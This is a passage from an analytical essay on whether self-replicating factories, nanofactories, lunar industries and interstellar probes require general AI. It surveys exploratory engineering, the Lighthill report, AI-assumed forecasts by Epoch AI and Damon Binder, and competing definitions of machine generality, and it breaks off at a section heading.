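Hardware has changed the first of Freitas and Merkle's three reasons. Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip announced in 2024, performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. This exceeds their main range for a human equivalent, though they mention other estimates as high as 10¹⁷. The chip's own memory holds about 1.5 × 10¹² bits, which is below their range, but disk drives can cheaply supply the rest. The chip draws roughly a kilowatt. The NASA team allowed its seed 1.7 megawatts, including 37 kilowatts for the central computer, which is enough to run a few dozen such chips, ignoring cooling.

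Matching a brain in raw speed does not make a chip as intelligent as a person, but Freitas and Merkle's cost argument was about raw speed and storage, so it has lost most of its force for a machine the size of a factory. It still holds for a robot the size of a blood cell, which could neither contain nor power such a chip.

The argument from complexity is still strong, though its form has changed. A builder today could install an existing general-purpose model instead of inventing an AI from scratch. But a fully self-replicating factory has to make everything it contains, and an advanced chip is about the hardest thing to make, which is why the NASA team listed microchips among its vitamin parts. A factory with a large model on board would have to import chips forever or reproduce one of the most demanding industries on Earth. A factory with simple controllers could use crude chips, so closure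 is much easier if the intelligence stays on Earth.

Safety remains a reason too. Freitas and Merkle treated the danger as something an AI would add to a replicator, but the NASA team suspected that some of it came from self-replication itself. The team reasoned that a machine reproducing in largely unstructured surroundings probably has to reprogram itself to some extent. It also has to analyse and repair its own parts, so it might learn to rewire any rules its makers had built in.

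How much intelligence a replicator needs depends less on the copying than on how well its designers know its environment, so the two views can be compatible. A computer virus needs no intelligence to copy itself because programmers have completely specified the environment it runs in. A mining robot on unfamiliar ground, however, encounters things that nobody described in advance.

Freitas and Merkle also predicted that basic replicators would come long before AI, noting that life began within about 0.8 billion years of Earth's formation, whereas human-level intelligence took more than 3.5 billion years longer. But evolution needed replication to start, and engineers can work on AI without first building replicators. By late 2026, language models were designing processors, and nobody had built a factory that could copy itself from raw materials. As with Drexler's guess about the Turing test,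 the kind of machine expected to be harder has progressed faster.

### Nanofactories do without replicators

If unfamiliar surroundings make intelligence necessary, one solution is to remove them. Chris Phoenix and Drexler took this approach in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), which revised one of the main ideas of *Engines of Creation* (1986). The assemblers in that book could replicate, and Drexler had warned that replicators loose in the environment might multiply out of control, a scenario that became famous as "grey goo".

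The molecular machinery in the 2004 version of a nanofactory is fixed in place and receives its instructions from outside. The factory doesn't need to move, live off natural resources or evolve. It could help make more factories, so production capacity could still grow very quickly, but it would contain no independent machine that could copy itself. Phoenix and Drexler said that this kind of manufacturing didn't require self-replicating machines, and that banning the construction of anything like a dangerous one was both possible and desirable.

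A nanofactory is designed to lack full closure. Its owner supplies the power, raw materials and design, and the machinery inside handles only what its designers intended. This is very close to von Neumann's sea of parts. The factory therefore needs almost no intelligence on board, but it stops when someone stops supplying it.

The drawback is that someone outside the factory must make every decision about what to produce and diagnose every fault that the factory cannot detect by itself. Phoenix and Drexler's paper therefore removes autonomous replication from the plan and leaves open who or what creates the designs. Nobody has yet shown that a nanofactory is possible, but one would run equally well on designs from people, automated engineering software or an AGI.

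### A lunar industry run by mice

The most detailed later plan for a self-expanding industry uses ordinary machinery and gives up strict self-replication too. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) starts with equipment too simple to copy itself. The first set weighs about 7.7 tons and consists of excavators, small chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar-cell maker, 3D printers and three humanoid robots. It builds a second set that is worse, because the first alloys from lunar soil are so poor that the machines have to be two and a half times as heavy. Each generation then improves on the last, until the sixth can make everything it needs. The plan is to go from something like the machines of the 1700s to modern industry in a few decades, which may be feasible because nobody has to reinvent the technology.

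Metzger and colleagues modelled the process in a spreadsheet. In the slower version, people land a total of 12 tons on the Moon and end up with an industry of 156 tons and 60 robots. In the faster one, they land 41 tons and end up with up to 40,000 tons of industry and up to 100,000 robots. Both versions depend on eventually making electronics locally. If the industry had to keep importing its chips, the mass of those imports would grow exponentially as the industry did.

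The plan's estimates of intelligence use a scale devised by the roboticist Hans Moravec:

- An insect-level robot gives fixed responses to what it senses.
- A lizard-level robot can recognise objects by their function and use this to guide its movements.
- At mouse level, a robot learns to do its task better from simple positive and negative feedback.
- At monkey level it has a mental model of the world, including other agents, so it can foresee events and guess what others intend.
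- Only a human-level robot can reason abstractly, generalise from particular cases and make decisions in the face of the unexpected.

Moravec expected robots to reach lizard-level intelligence by 2020 and advance one level each decade, reaching human level by 2050. Metzger and colleagues write that robots on the Moon need only mouse-level intelligence by the end of bootstrapping. Learning from feedback matters because industrial methods developed on Earth will need adjusting to lunar conditions. Robots will need the higher abilities in places such as Pluto, where radioed help takes hours to arrive.

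The paper's table of the generations seems to conflict with the mouse-level claim in its text. The table lists mouse-level robots for the fourth and fifth generations but monkey-level robots for the sixth, which is nearly fully autonomous and the first to make all its own electronics. Most likely, the text gives the minimum needed, while the table gives the level expected to be available by then. The paper adds that the robots sent on to the asteroids might be at monkey level or higher, depending on how fast the work went. A programme that began when the paper was written and took the 20 years it allows would end in the 2030s, between Moravec's dates for mouse and monkey. Still, the mouse-level claim fits the loosely supervised fifth generation better than the independent industry at the end.

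In this plan, people on Earth help the robots with work that is hard to picture mice doing alone, such as building a lithography machine, the device that prints circuits onto chips. At first, people operate every robot. Because of the signal delay, an operator works in a simulated copy of the scene, and the robot on the Moon imitates the operator's movements as closely as it can. From the third generation on, the robots gradually take over, first as experiments and then under close supervision. Technologists on Earth supply the engineering knowledge throughout. Each robot therefore needs mouse-level intelligence only for what it has to work out itself, because the people on Earth provide the system's general intelligence.

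Metzger and colleagues state that their model leaves out the cost of developing the technology and the labour of operating it remotely until it becomes autonomous. As a rough estimate, with one operator per robot and three shifts a day, the 60 robots of the slow version would need 180 operators, and the 100,000 robots of the fast version would need 300,000. After bootstrapping, the model has the industry tripling every year, so there would soon be too few people to operate the robots remotely. A lunar industry can therefore rely on human intelligence indefinitely if it stays small, but not if it grows to rival Earth's.

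In the model, landing more mass or allowing more time can also make up for some limits in the robots' ability. If the robots take three times as long to assemble each machine, the mass that people have to land rises from 41 to about 83 tons, because the early generations need more robots from Earth. Planners can instead keep the mass down by accepting a delay of six to eight years. If the robots work three times as fast, about 12 tons is enough. Slow robots within this range still finish the job, but extra time would not help robots that cannot work out why the refinery has stopped.

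Moravec's scale also has a weakness in assuming that machines will gain abilities in roughly the order animals did. Design Conductor traced a fault in a processor to its cause, which looks like abstract reasoning, yet it has no body and has never been able to find its way around a kitchen. A lunar factory might therefore have software that can diagnose faults before it has robots as capable as a mouse.

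### Probes that nobody can help

In all the plans so far, people are within reach. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, considered a case in which there are none. They used exploratory engineering to study how hard it would be for a civilisation to send self-replicating probes to every galaxy it could reach. They asked because, if it is easy, the absence of alien probes in our neighbourhood is even more puzzling than it already seemed.

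They assume, first, that people will eventually be able to do under their own control whatever nature already does, and from this they infer that both self-replicators and AI will arrive within the next few millennia. They interpret AI broadly, allowing that it might consist of programmed cells or modified animal brains. Second, they assume that "any task that can be performed, can be automated", so they treat even dismantling a planet as a matter of time, energy and enough machines to build more machines.

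Armstrong and Sandberg assume a replicator weighing 30 grams, including the AI and its manipulator arms. They take their upper limit from an earlier design by Freitas, which needed only basic AI, weighed 500 tons and took 500 years to copy itself. They argue that storage is no obstacle, since they estimate the connections in a human brain at about 100 terabytes, which would weigh just under a microgram at the density of DNA. At such densities, the gap between a replicator's memory and a mind's, which Freitas and Merkle relied on, adds almost no weight.

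Armstrong and Sandberg do not claim to manage without strong AI. But other authors make assumptions like their second one, that any task can be automated, while claiming that no general AI is involved. Taken literally, this assumption means that for every task there is some machine that can do it. It does not follow that one machine can do every task, just as a world in which every lock has a key need not contain a master key, so separate narrow programs could be enough.

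A probe in another galaxy has to carry all the programs it will need, and so does any industry that is meant to run without people. Someone or something must also choose the right program for each task. If the tasks include diagnosing unfamiliar faults, designing new machines and automating jobs that did not exist before, then a collection of programs that covers them all matches people across most cognitive work. By the usual definition, that collection is an AGI, whatever its internal structure. The assumption that "any task" can be automated avoids requiring general AI only if it means any task that people could have listed before the launch.

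Such a list may or may not be enough for a probe. Armstrong and Sandberg compare their replicator to an acorn, which they describe as a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making more acorns. An acorn does this in varied soil and weather with no intelligence, so it is a strong counterexample to the idea that replication in unstructured surroundings requires a mind. But evolution worked on the design for an immense time, and oaks reproduce successfully even though nearly every acorn fails. Designers of a probe without onboard AI could imitate this by testing the design very thoroughly and sending far more probes than need to succeed. Asteroids would also be an easier setting, since they have no weather or animals.

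Limiting the probe's intelligence would have some appeal as a safety measure, for the reasons Freitas and Merkle gave. The NASA team discussed a related limit on reproduction, in which a manufacturer could sell a "mule", a factory that cannot copy itself because it lacks some vital software or process. The team expected a black market in kits to restore the missing piece, and doubted that any government or company could hold back the technology for long.

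The obvious way to do this for probes is to have people at home approve each round of copying and send solutions to problems the probes cannot solve. This becomes less practical with distance. A signal takes two and a half seconds to travel to the Moon and back. A probe at the nearest star would wait more than eight years for an answer, which is tolerable if the work is not urgent, and one in the Andromeda galaxy would wait about five million years. The NASA team considered only our own galaxy, and even there thought that interstellar probes might need an extremely high level of autonomy to manage their operations and reason about what they found.

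## Why do authors leave strong AI out of their plans?

Armstrong and Sandberg gave their probe an onboard AI, while Drexler kept human-like AI out of his 1986 forecast, though both relied on exploratory engineering. This method gives a good reason to leave strong AI, meaning AI with human-level breadth, out of a design, but a much weaker reason to leave it out of a forecast. Some authors also had to consider their credibility.

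### What exploratory engineering lets in

In the Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward* (1991), Drexler, Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit define exploratory engineering as combining engineering principles with known scientific facts to picture future technological possibilities. The engineer picks a task, such as reaching orbit, and sketches a device made only of parts whose behaviour existing science can predict. The design can be clumsy, and nobody has to know yet how to make the parts. If calculations show the device would work even with generous safety margins, later engineers with better tools should be able to do at least as well. The design is therefore a lower bound on what future technology can do, as Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) explains.

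This work aims to produce knowledge, so it doesn't matter that nobody is building anything. In *Theoretical Applied Science*, Nick Szabo compares it to theoretical computer science and says its purpose is to determine what people can and can't possibly build.

Drexler and his co-authors illustrate the method with a diagram of all the technologies that the laws of nature permit. One region holds what today's factories can make, and another holds what today's science understands. Bridges and gearboxes are in both. Exploratory engineers work on things that science understands but factories cannot yet make.

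An artificial mind was in neither region in 1986. An engineer could calculate whether a molecular bearing would turn, but nobody could design a thinking machine and calculate how well it would think. A plan that included one would have had a part of unknown performance, so its lower bound would have been useless.

The diagram also shows that the method is likely to miss technologies in the opposite region, which people can make by trial and error without having a theory of them. Large language models turned out to belong there. Their developers can build them but cannot reliably predict what a new one will be able to do. An exploratory engineer who admits only what science understands will not foresee such a technology, even when it is close.

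Armstrong and Sandberg could include AI because they assume that people will eventually be able to do whatever nature does. Brains exist, so on this assumption a mind can be built, but the assumption doesn't show how one would work. They acknowledge that it is much easier to show that a machine is compatible with known physics than to estimate when, how or whether anyone could build it.

Drexler used the same kind of argument when he described copying a brain in faster hardware. But most of his forecast would still hold if nobody ever built an AI, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg's probe needs one.

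### Rockets, satellites and the missing failures

The method's best-known success is a Russian schoolteacher's work on rockets. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for the speed a rocket can gain:

Δ*v* = *v*ₑ ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

Here *v*ₑ is the speed of the exhaust, *m*₀ the mass of the fuelled rocket and *m*₁ its mass without fuel. Reaching low orbit requires a speed of about 7.8 kilometres per second, ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity on the way up. Burning hydrogen and oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the fuelled rocket must weigh about six times as much as the empty one, which is hard but feasible. Gunpowder gives an exhaust speed of roughly 1 kilometre per second, so the fuelled rocket would have to weigh about 2,400 times as much as the empty one.

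John Walker points out in a review on his website Fourmilab that Tsiolkovsky could not have built the engines, tanks or guidance systems. Tsiolkovsky only had to show that no physical law stood in the way. The first rocket reached space 41 years later.

Arthur C. Clarke, the British science fiction writer, proposed in 1945 that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay radio and telephone signals around nearly the whole world. He imagined them as space stations with people on board, but the ones engineers began launching about 19 years later were uncrewed. Clarke assumed less automation than engineers later achieved and was still right that the relays were feasible, so his proposal was a sound lower bound on what technology could do.

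Both examples come from *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Its writers admit that they chose the examples to make their point, and that the record might look far worse if it included all the failed attempts. A fair test would start from a list of proposals drawn up before the results were known, which Epoch AI does not provide.

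Failures of the method are also hard to recognise, because a machine that nobody builds may be impossible, too expensive or simply unwanted. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit mention the undersea cities that magazines used to promise, and ask who would want to live in such a damp, chilly place. An unbuilt design therefore seldom counts against the method, even though a success counts in its favour. Scientific errors are easier to catch, such as the idea that pills could replace meals, when the calories a person needs take up too much room to fit in pills.

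### What critics say about Drexler's forecasts

Drexler's forecasts went beyond his method. *Looking Forward* avoids predicting which technology will win, but it also says that the nanotechnology breakthrough seems to be a matter "for our own" generation. Thirty-five years later, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler.

The economist Robin Hanson separates Drexler's technical claims from his claims about timing in *My Critique Of Drexler*, a response to Drexler's book *Radical Abundance* (2013). He admires the engineering and thinks that little in the technical work is likely to be very wrong. But he finds no argument for expecting advanced nanotechnology soon or suddenly, except that people who had it could do many things quickly. He notes that jet planes can circle the world in a day or two, but that this hardly meant the first industrial nation could take over the world.

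Hanson guessed that the field had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, leaving one to three centuries to go, though at a steady pace his percentages imply about 60 to 240 more years. A reader commented that the estimate was reasonable if human minds did all the work, but that sophisticated machine intelligence could speed things up a great deal, which neither Hanson's estimate nor Drexler's physics can confirm or rule out.

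Other critics doubt the engineering too. The physicist Richard Jones argues in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* that Drexler's supporters underestimate the strong forces between surfaces and the constant jostling of molecules at very small scales. He also sees a huge gap between present technology and the goal. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found too little consensus on feasibility to judge how useful policy research would be. Leaving out AI removed one uncertain component from Drexler's plan, but the feasibility of the assemblers remained in dispute.

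### The Lighthill report

Authors who wrote about machines in the 1970s and 1980s also had to consider how research funders saw AI. British funders had a low opinion of it, largely because of a report by the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill. In 1971 Brian Flowers, chair of the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, asked Lighthill for an outsider's opinion of the field. Lighthill charged for 39 days' work (Agar, 2020, *What is science for?*). He finished in July 1972, and the council published the report the next year.

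Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divided the field into three categories:

- Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people with machines for specific purposes, from reading printed text to designing and assembling whole products.
- Category C used computer models to study the brain and nervous system.
- Category B was the "bridge" between them. It consisted of building robots, by which he meant devices or programs that imitated human abilities such as hand-eye coordination or common sense without doing useful work.

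Lighthill thought that automation and brain modelling had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped. He judged that the work meant to connect the two had failed, and he didn't think AI was a coherent field without it.

Lighthill blamed much of the disappointment on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid multiplication of possibilities as a problem grows. With ten options at each of ten steps, there are ten billion possible sequences. Programs avoided this only when people gave them detailed knowledge of one subject, as chemists had done for DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory data. A general-purpose problem solver seemed to him "as remote as ever". He predicted that AI would split up over the next 25 years, with automation becoming more specialised and moving closer to ordinary engineering.

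Lighthill's forecast was good for the period he chose, which ended in 1997, the year the highly specialised Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. But he was too pessimistic about particular tasks, such as recognising handwritten characters, which he called completely out of reach.

Lighthill's category A is close to what Drexler later called technical AI. Both men accepted automated design but treated general, humanlike machines separately, for different reasons. Lighthill thought research on those machines was going badly, whereas Drexler expected them eventually but thought nobody could say when.

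John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence in the 1950s, replied that the three categories left out the field's main work. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, he said that AI was the study of the structure of information and of problem solving for its own sake, whether or not the results helped industry or biology. For instance, chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is a human or a computer.

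Lighthill had praised an automatic landing system that used conventional control engineering and outperformed human pilots. McCarthy answered that it relied on radio signals and a clear, straight runway. An aircraft that had to find a dirt strip by sight and check it for cows and potholes would need AI, he argued. In this example, as with the lunar factory, unpredictable surroundings require broader abilities, so automation can't be separated from general research in the way Lighthill separated them.

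McCarthy also conceded that many researchers reported that a computer had done something new without explaining how, and that inventors of general schemes had published predictions that failed.

Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, gave the harshest account of the effects of Lighthill's report. In *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990), he says that the council had already endorsed a review by its own computing committee that recommended more support for machine intelligence, but Lighthill's report pushed that plan aside. Edinburgh's robot project lost its support in February 1973, funding collapsed, and many of the best young researchers went abroad.

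Michie had lost more than almost anyone, so his account needs checking against others. Lighthill told the council in 1982 that the changes after his report had helped AI at Edinburgh flourish, according to a letter Agar found. Agar also shows that the council gave Lighthill early guidance on the direction of his supposedly independent report. The council may therefore already have been looking for reasons to cut back, in which case the report caused less of the damage than Michie believed.

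### A programme that avoided the words "artificial intelligence"

British government funding returned in the 1980s with the Alvey programme for advanced computing. Michie writes that its officials and academic advisers scrupulously avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and spoke instead of "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems", or IKBS. The choice of name affected which research got money. People could justify work on planning and search as operations research, the mathematics of running organisations efficiently, but machine learning was hard to fit in without openly departing from Lighthill's view.

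The new name is documented, but the motive is Michie's tentative inference. The case also concerns only one country, and in the United States, NASA's 1980 summer study was openly about machine intelligence.

Researchers could also dislike the term for purely scientific reasons. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), Michie called it "not an entirely happy one", because the science concerned intelligent processes wherever they occur and "artificial" overemphasized machines.

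### How far boundary-work explains the futurists

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary-work" in 1983 for the way scientists draw a line between their own work and something less respectable to protect their authority, money or independence. One of his cases was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who stressed that science was practical when he compared it with religion and that it was pure when he compared it with engineering.

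Lighthill's report fits this description well, since in it he decided which research counted as serious. Michie's complaint that the council should have asked someone from the field fits it too.

Drexler and his colleagues separated some ideas about the future from others to protect their credibility. In 1986 Drexler said openly that he wanted readers who rejected thinking machines to take automated engineering seriously. In *Looking Forward*, he and his co-authors borrow three Japanese terms to classify ideas about the future, putting nanotechnology under hopes and expected developments, and antigravity boots under the merely imaginary. They also complain that scientists look down on anyone who writes for the public in plain English.

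Drexler told a London audience in 2018 that for years people could talk about nanotechnology but not advanced AI, and that the situation had since reversed. Among themselves, nanotechnology enthusiasts had talked about AI all along. According to the Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI*, people at its meetings had been asking which of the two would come first since its first conference, some twenty years earlier. Gieryn's idea would lead us to expect enthusiasts to discuss AI freely among themselves but find it awkward to raise in public.

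Boundary-work explains the designs themselves much less well. Drexler predicted genuine AI in 1986, which an author who cared only about respectability would probably not have done. Freitas and Merkle left AI out of replicators to keep them simple and safe, and these reasons would hold even if AI had been widely admired. Lighthill's report may plausibly have influenced these authors, but none of them says so, and the link is inferred from the mood of the period.

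The clearest case of exclusion in Drexler's career concerned nanotechnology. In 2000 the United States set up a billion-dollar National Nanotechnology Initiative, whose plan described building large structures atom by atom. According to Walker, researchers who wanted the money for other work then redefined "nanotechnology" to exclude such construction. Drexler gave up the term and began to write about "atomically precise manufacturing". Walker despises government science funding, so his account of the researchers' motives should be treated with some caution, but Drexler's books clearly show the change in vocabulary.

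### When leaving AI out stops being cautious

An argument that something is possible is stronger when it needs fewer assumptions. If a lunar factory would work without strong AI, it would also work in a world that has strong AI, so a critic can't refute the plan by doubting that strong AI will exist. This holds only if the plan really doesn't need strong AI. Metzger and colleagues' lunar industry avoids needing it only by relying on human operators on Earth, so its designers have to include those operators in the plan's requirements.

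Leaving AI out of a forecast amounts to predicting that people will do all the research, which is a strong claim about the next century. If capable AI comes first, the forecast's dates will probably be too late, and it may get the order of events wrong. A lower bound on capability is also the wrong kind of caution for someone worried about misuse, who needs to know the most an opponent might be able to do.

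This has already happened to Drexler's forecast. AI has moved far ahead of nanotechnology, and he now argues in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that AI is speeding up nanotechnology. He cites tools such as RoseTTAFold All-Atom, a specialised model for predicting and designing biological molecules. AI can therefore matter to a forecast without being strong AI.

Epoch AI's essay, published in July 2026, proposes a way to put AI back in. Its writers observe that people have thought hard about how capable future AI might be but rarely about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. They suggest three steps:

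1. Choose a technology and define it concretely, such as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward.
2. State assumptions about AI, including how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control. One might assume, for instance, that each can replace a remote human worker and needs one H100, a data-centre chip.
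3. Estimate how long these workers would take, or what resources they would need.

The second step avoids the problem that kept strong AI out of exploratory engineering, because the analyst stipulates what the AI can do and doesn't have to explain how it works. The conclusion then has the form "if there were such workers, this would follow", and a reader who doubts the condition can still check the rest of the argument.

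Epoch AI adds that if a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. If we found that expert-level AIs would fail, we would learn little about smarter ones, but Epoch AI suggests we would at least learn which abilities people should be arguing about.

### Binder's solar economy

Epoch AI's writers could think of only one public example of such an analysis, by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder assumes AGI and abundant robot labour and asks how fast energy production could then grow. He sets atomically precise manufacturing aside as speculative, whereas Drexler had assumed it and left out AGI.

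The central quantity is the energy payback time, the time a power system needs to produce the energy used to build it. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. If all the output goes into making more panels, their number can double in about seven days at best, because each new panel also supplies energy for making more. The doubling time is the payback time multiplied by ln 2 (about 0.69).

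Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them, mostly because manufacturers build them to last for decades. Binder designs his panel to last one year. It is a plastic film, similar to the sheeting farmers lay over soil, with two extremely thin light-absorbing layers inside. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, and robots unroll it and staple it to the ground. Batteries made mainly from iron ore store energy for the night.

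With storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system takes about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. Including the energy needed to build the factories that make the system gives a doubling time of at least 13 days. Construction and processing delays raise this to 16 days. The shortest doubling times for his four designs stay between about ten days and a month, even if every link in the supply chain adds 12 days of delay.

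These figures are limits on growth, and Binder acknowledges what they leave out. A key battery catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, but the design needs it to last a year. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, a few doublings above present world power. Robots and computer chips need much longer supply chains than plastic film, and may hold the economy back more than energy does. In his model of an automated economy with today's production methods, making energy free would shorten the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder uses standard data on US industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

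Moorhouse interviewed Binder in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). The person who reposted the interview on a discussion forum objected that Binder shows such an explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. Hanson made much the same complaint about Drexler. Stating the AI assumption openly makes a forecast easier to check, but it doesn't show how likely the assumption is to come true.

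Binder's model is also little help in judging how much intelligence the work requires. He uses AGI in it mainly as a source of labour and a reason to expect short delays. The payback time comes from the chemistry of plastics, aluminium and iron, so it would be the same if a large set of narrow robots did the work. General intelligence would matter more for the decades of engineering progress that Binder assumes, such as making the new solar cells at scale. He worked out the design with help from Claude Opus 4.7, so a general-purpose model has already done some of the exploratory engineering.

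## Where does narrow capability end and general capability begin?

Binder can simply assume AGI. Deciding whether a plan needs AGI at all is harder. It takes a test that separates narrow systems from general ones, and researchers have proposed several tests that disagree about the same machine. Four systems show how far apart the answers can be:

- OpenROAD is the silicon compiler that turns a circuit description into a chip layout.
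- AlphaFold is an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.
- The lunar factory is the industry that Metzger and colleagues planned, at the stage when its robots learn from simple feedback, as a mouse does, and people on Earth supervise them loosely.
- The general-purpose model is a large language model of late 2026, which also handles images, uses software tools and can work on one task for hours.

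### Counting kinds of task

The most direct test is to count the kinds of task a system can do. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies systems in a grid by breadth and performance. Narrow systems do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while general systems do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and recognizing when to ask a person for help.

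The rows measure performance. A Level 1 system does at least as well as an unskilled person, and a Level 2 system does at least as well as the median skilled adult. Levels 3 and 4 require performance at the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a Level 5 system outperforms everyone. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. From Level 2 up, the comparison is only with people who have the relevant skill, so a model's English is measured against that of fluent writers.

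Morris and colleagues put AlphaFold at Level 5 in the narrow column and the chatbots of 2023 at Level 1 in the general column, because the chatbots wrote short essays and simple code competently but did most other things no better than an unskilled person. The late-2026 model clearly belongs in the general column, probably at Level 2 or higher, since it beats the median skilled adult at much writing, programming and mathematics. Nobody can settle its exact level, because the grid lacks the standard set of test tasks it needs. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the grid, finds that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that no fixed procedure governs how the levels or tests may change, and that decisions about those changes remain linked to the laboratory that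 wrote the grid.

Morris and colleagues want to judge systems by what they can do, not how they do it, yet they put calculators and compilers at Level 0, "No AI". This is inconsistent, because a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic and so belongs at Level 5 on performance alone. OpenROAD is also a compiler, so it would be at Level 0 even though it does a skilled engineer's work in a day.

The lunar factory is narrow on this grid no matter how many trades it covers, because physical skills add to a system's generality but cannot establish it. Its supervisors on Earth make it harder to classify. Morris and colleagues use the category "General Non-AI" for arrangements such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, in which people do small tasks through a website, and a lunar factory that sends its hard problems to Earth partly resembles these.

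A grid with two columns also makes generality a matter of yes or no. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat it as a matter of degree and distinguish five levels above zero:

- G.1 is mastery of one task, such as a single game.
- G.2 is mastery of closely related tasks, such as board games in general.
- G.3 is success in domains that need different mental abilities, for example language and logic.
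- G.4 covers the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5 covers all of them.

They grade the Go program AlphaGo at G.1, Waymo's self-driving car at G.2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3. They grade autonomy separately, and rate the car higher than both language models. On the G scale, AlphaFold and OpenROAD are at G.1, and the late-2026 model fits most naturally at G.4.

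The lunar factory could be at G.2 or G.3, depending on whether mining, refining and assembly count as one domain or several. Any count of tasks has this problem, because tasks have no natural unit. Someone who counted each protein as a separate task could call AlphaFold very broad.

### Reward in every possible environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, rather than by a list of tasks. They make that range as wide as they can, counting as an environment anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins the coins if the guess is right. A good player guesses one head each time, but changes strategy if the results suggest that the coins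 are biased.

Their formula adds up the agent's success in all such environments:

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- *Υ*(*π*) is the agent's universal intelligence.
- *μ* is one environment, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
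- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

The factor 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. An environment that takes 10 bits has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

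Specialists can rank low on this measure. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very simple learner, which keeps a table of what followed each action, repeats the best action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. Chess has a small weight because its rules take many bits to describe, and Deep Blue fails to exploit even trivial patterns anywhere else. For the same reason, OpenROAD and AlphaFold should rank below the lunar robots, which learn from reward. The late-2026 model probably ranks far above all three.

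We can only say "probably" because no program can compute *K* for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a random sample of environments instead, and Legg and Veness (2011) tried to develop a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The ranking can also change with the programming language used to measure length. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and decision making, but rejects the use of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, to justify the weights.

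The weights are a more practical problem for anyone interested in automation. A refinery takes a very long program to describe, so running one well adds almost nothing to the score. An agent could score very well by solving tiny puzzles and still be useless in a factory. Legg and Hutter also suspect that people may not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

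### The speed of learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he points out that developers can produce almost any amount of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice, and that the resulting system may be unable to do anything new. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks, taking into account its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience, and how far the new situations differ from those it practised on. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up with more skill is the more intelligent.

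If OpenROAD applies fixed methods, it scores zero, because its skill comes from the engineers who wrote those methods. AlphaFold scores low because its accuracy comes from a design and a training process made specifically for proteins. A lunar robot that adjusts its digging after a few failures scores higher than both, but only within its own job.

The late-2026 model could score very high or very low, depending on whether its learning is measured from the user's first example or from the start of training. Given a few examples in an invented notation, it can often continue correctly, which looks like extremely fast learning. But it had already trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Chollet proposes comparing AI with people on the basis of similar built-in knowledge, but it's hard to see how to remove most of what a language model knows before testing it.

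*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that learning efficiency captures everything we intuitively mean by intelligence. A factory owner might share that doubt, because if the work stays the same, skill learned from huge amounts of data is as useful as skill learned from one demonstration. Learning efficiency matters when the work keeps changing or when mistakes are too expensive to learn from.

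### A profile of human abilities

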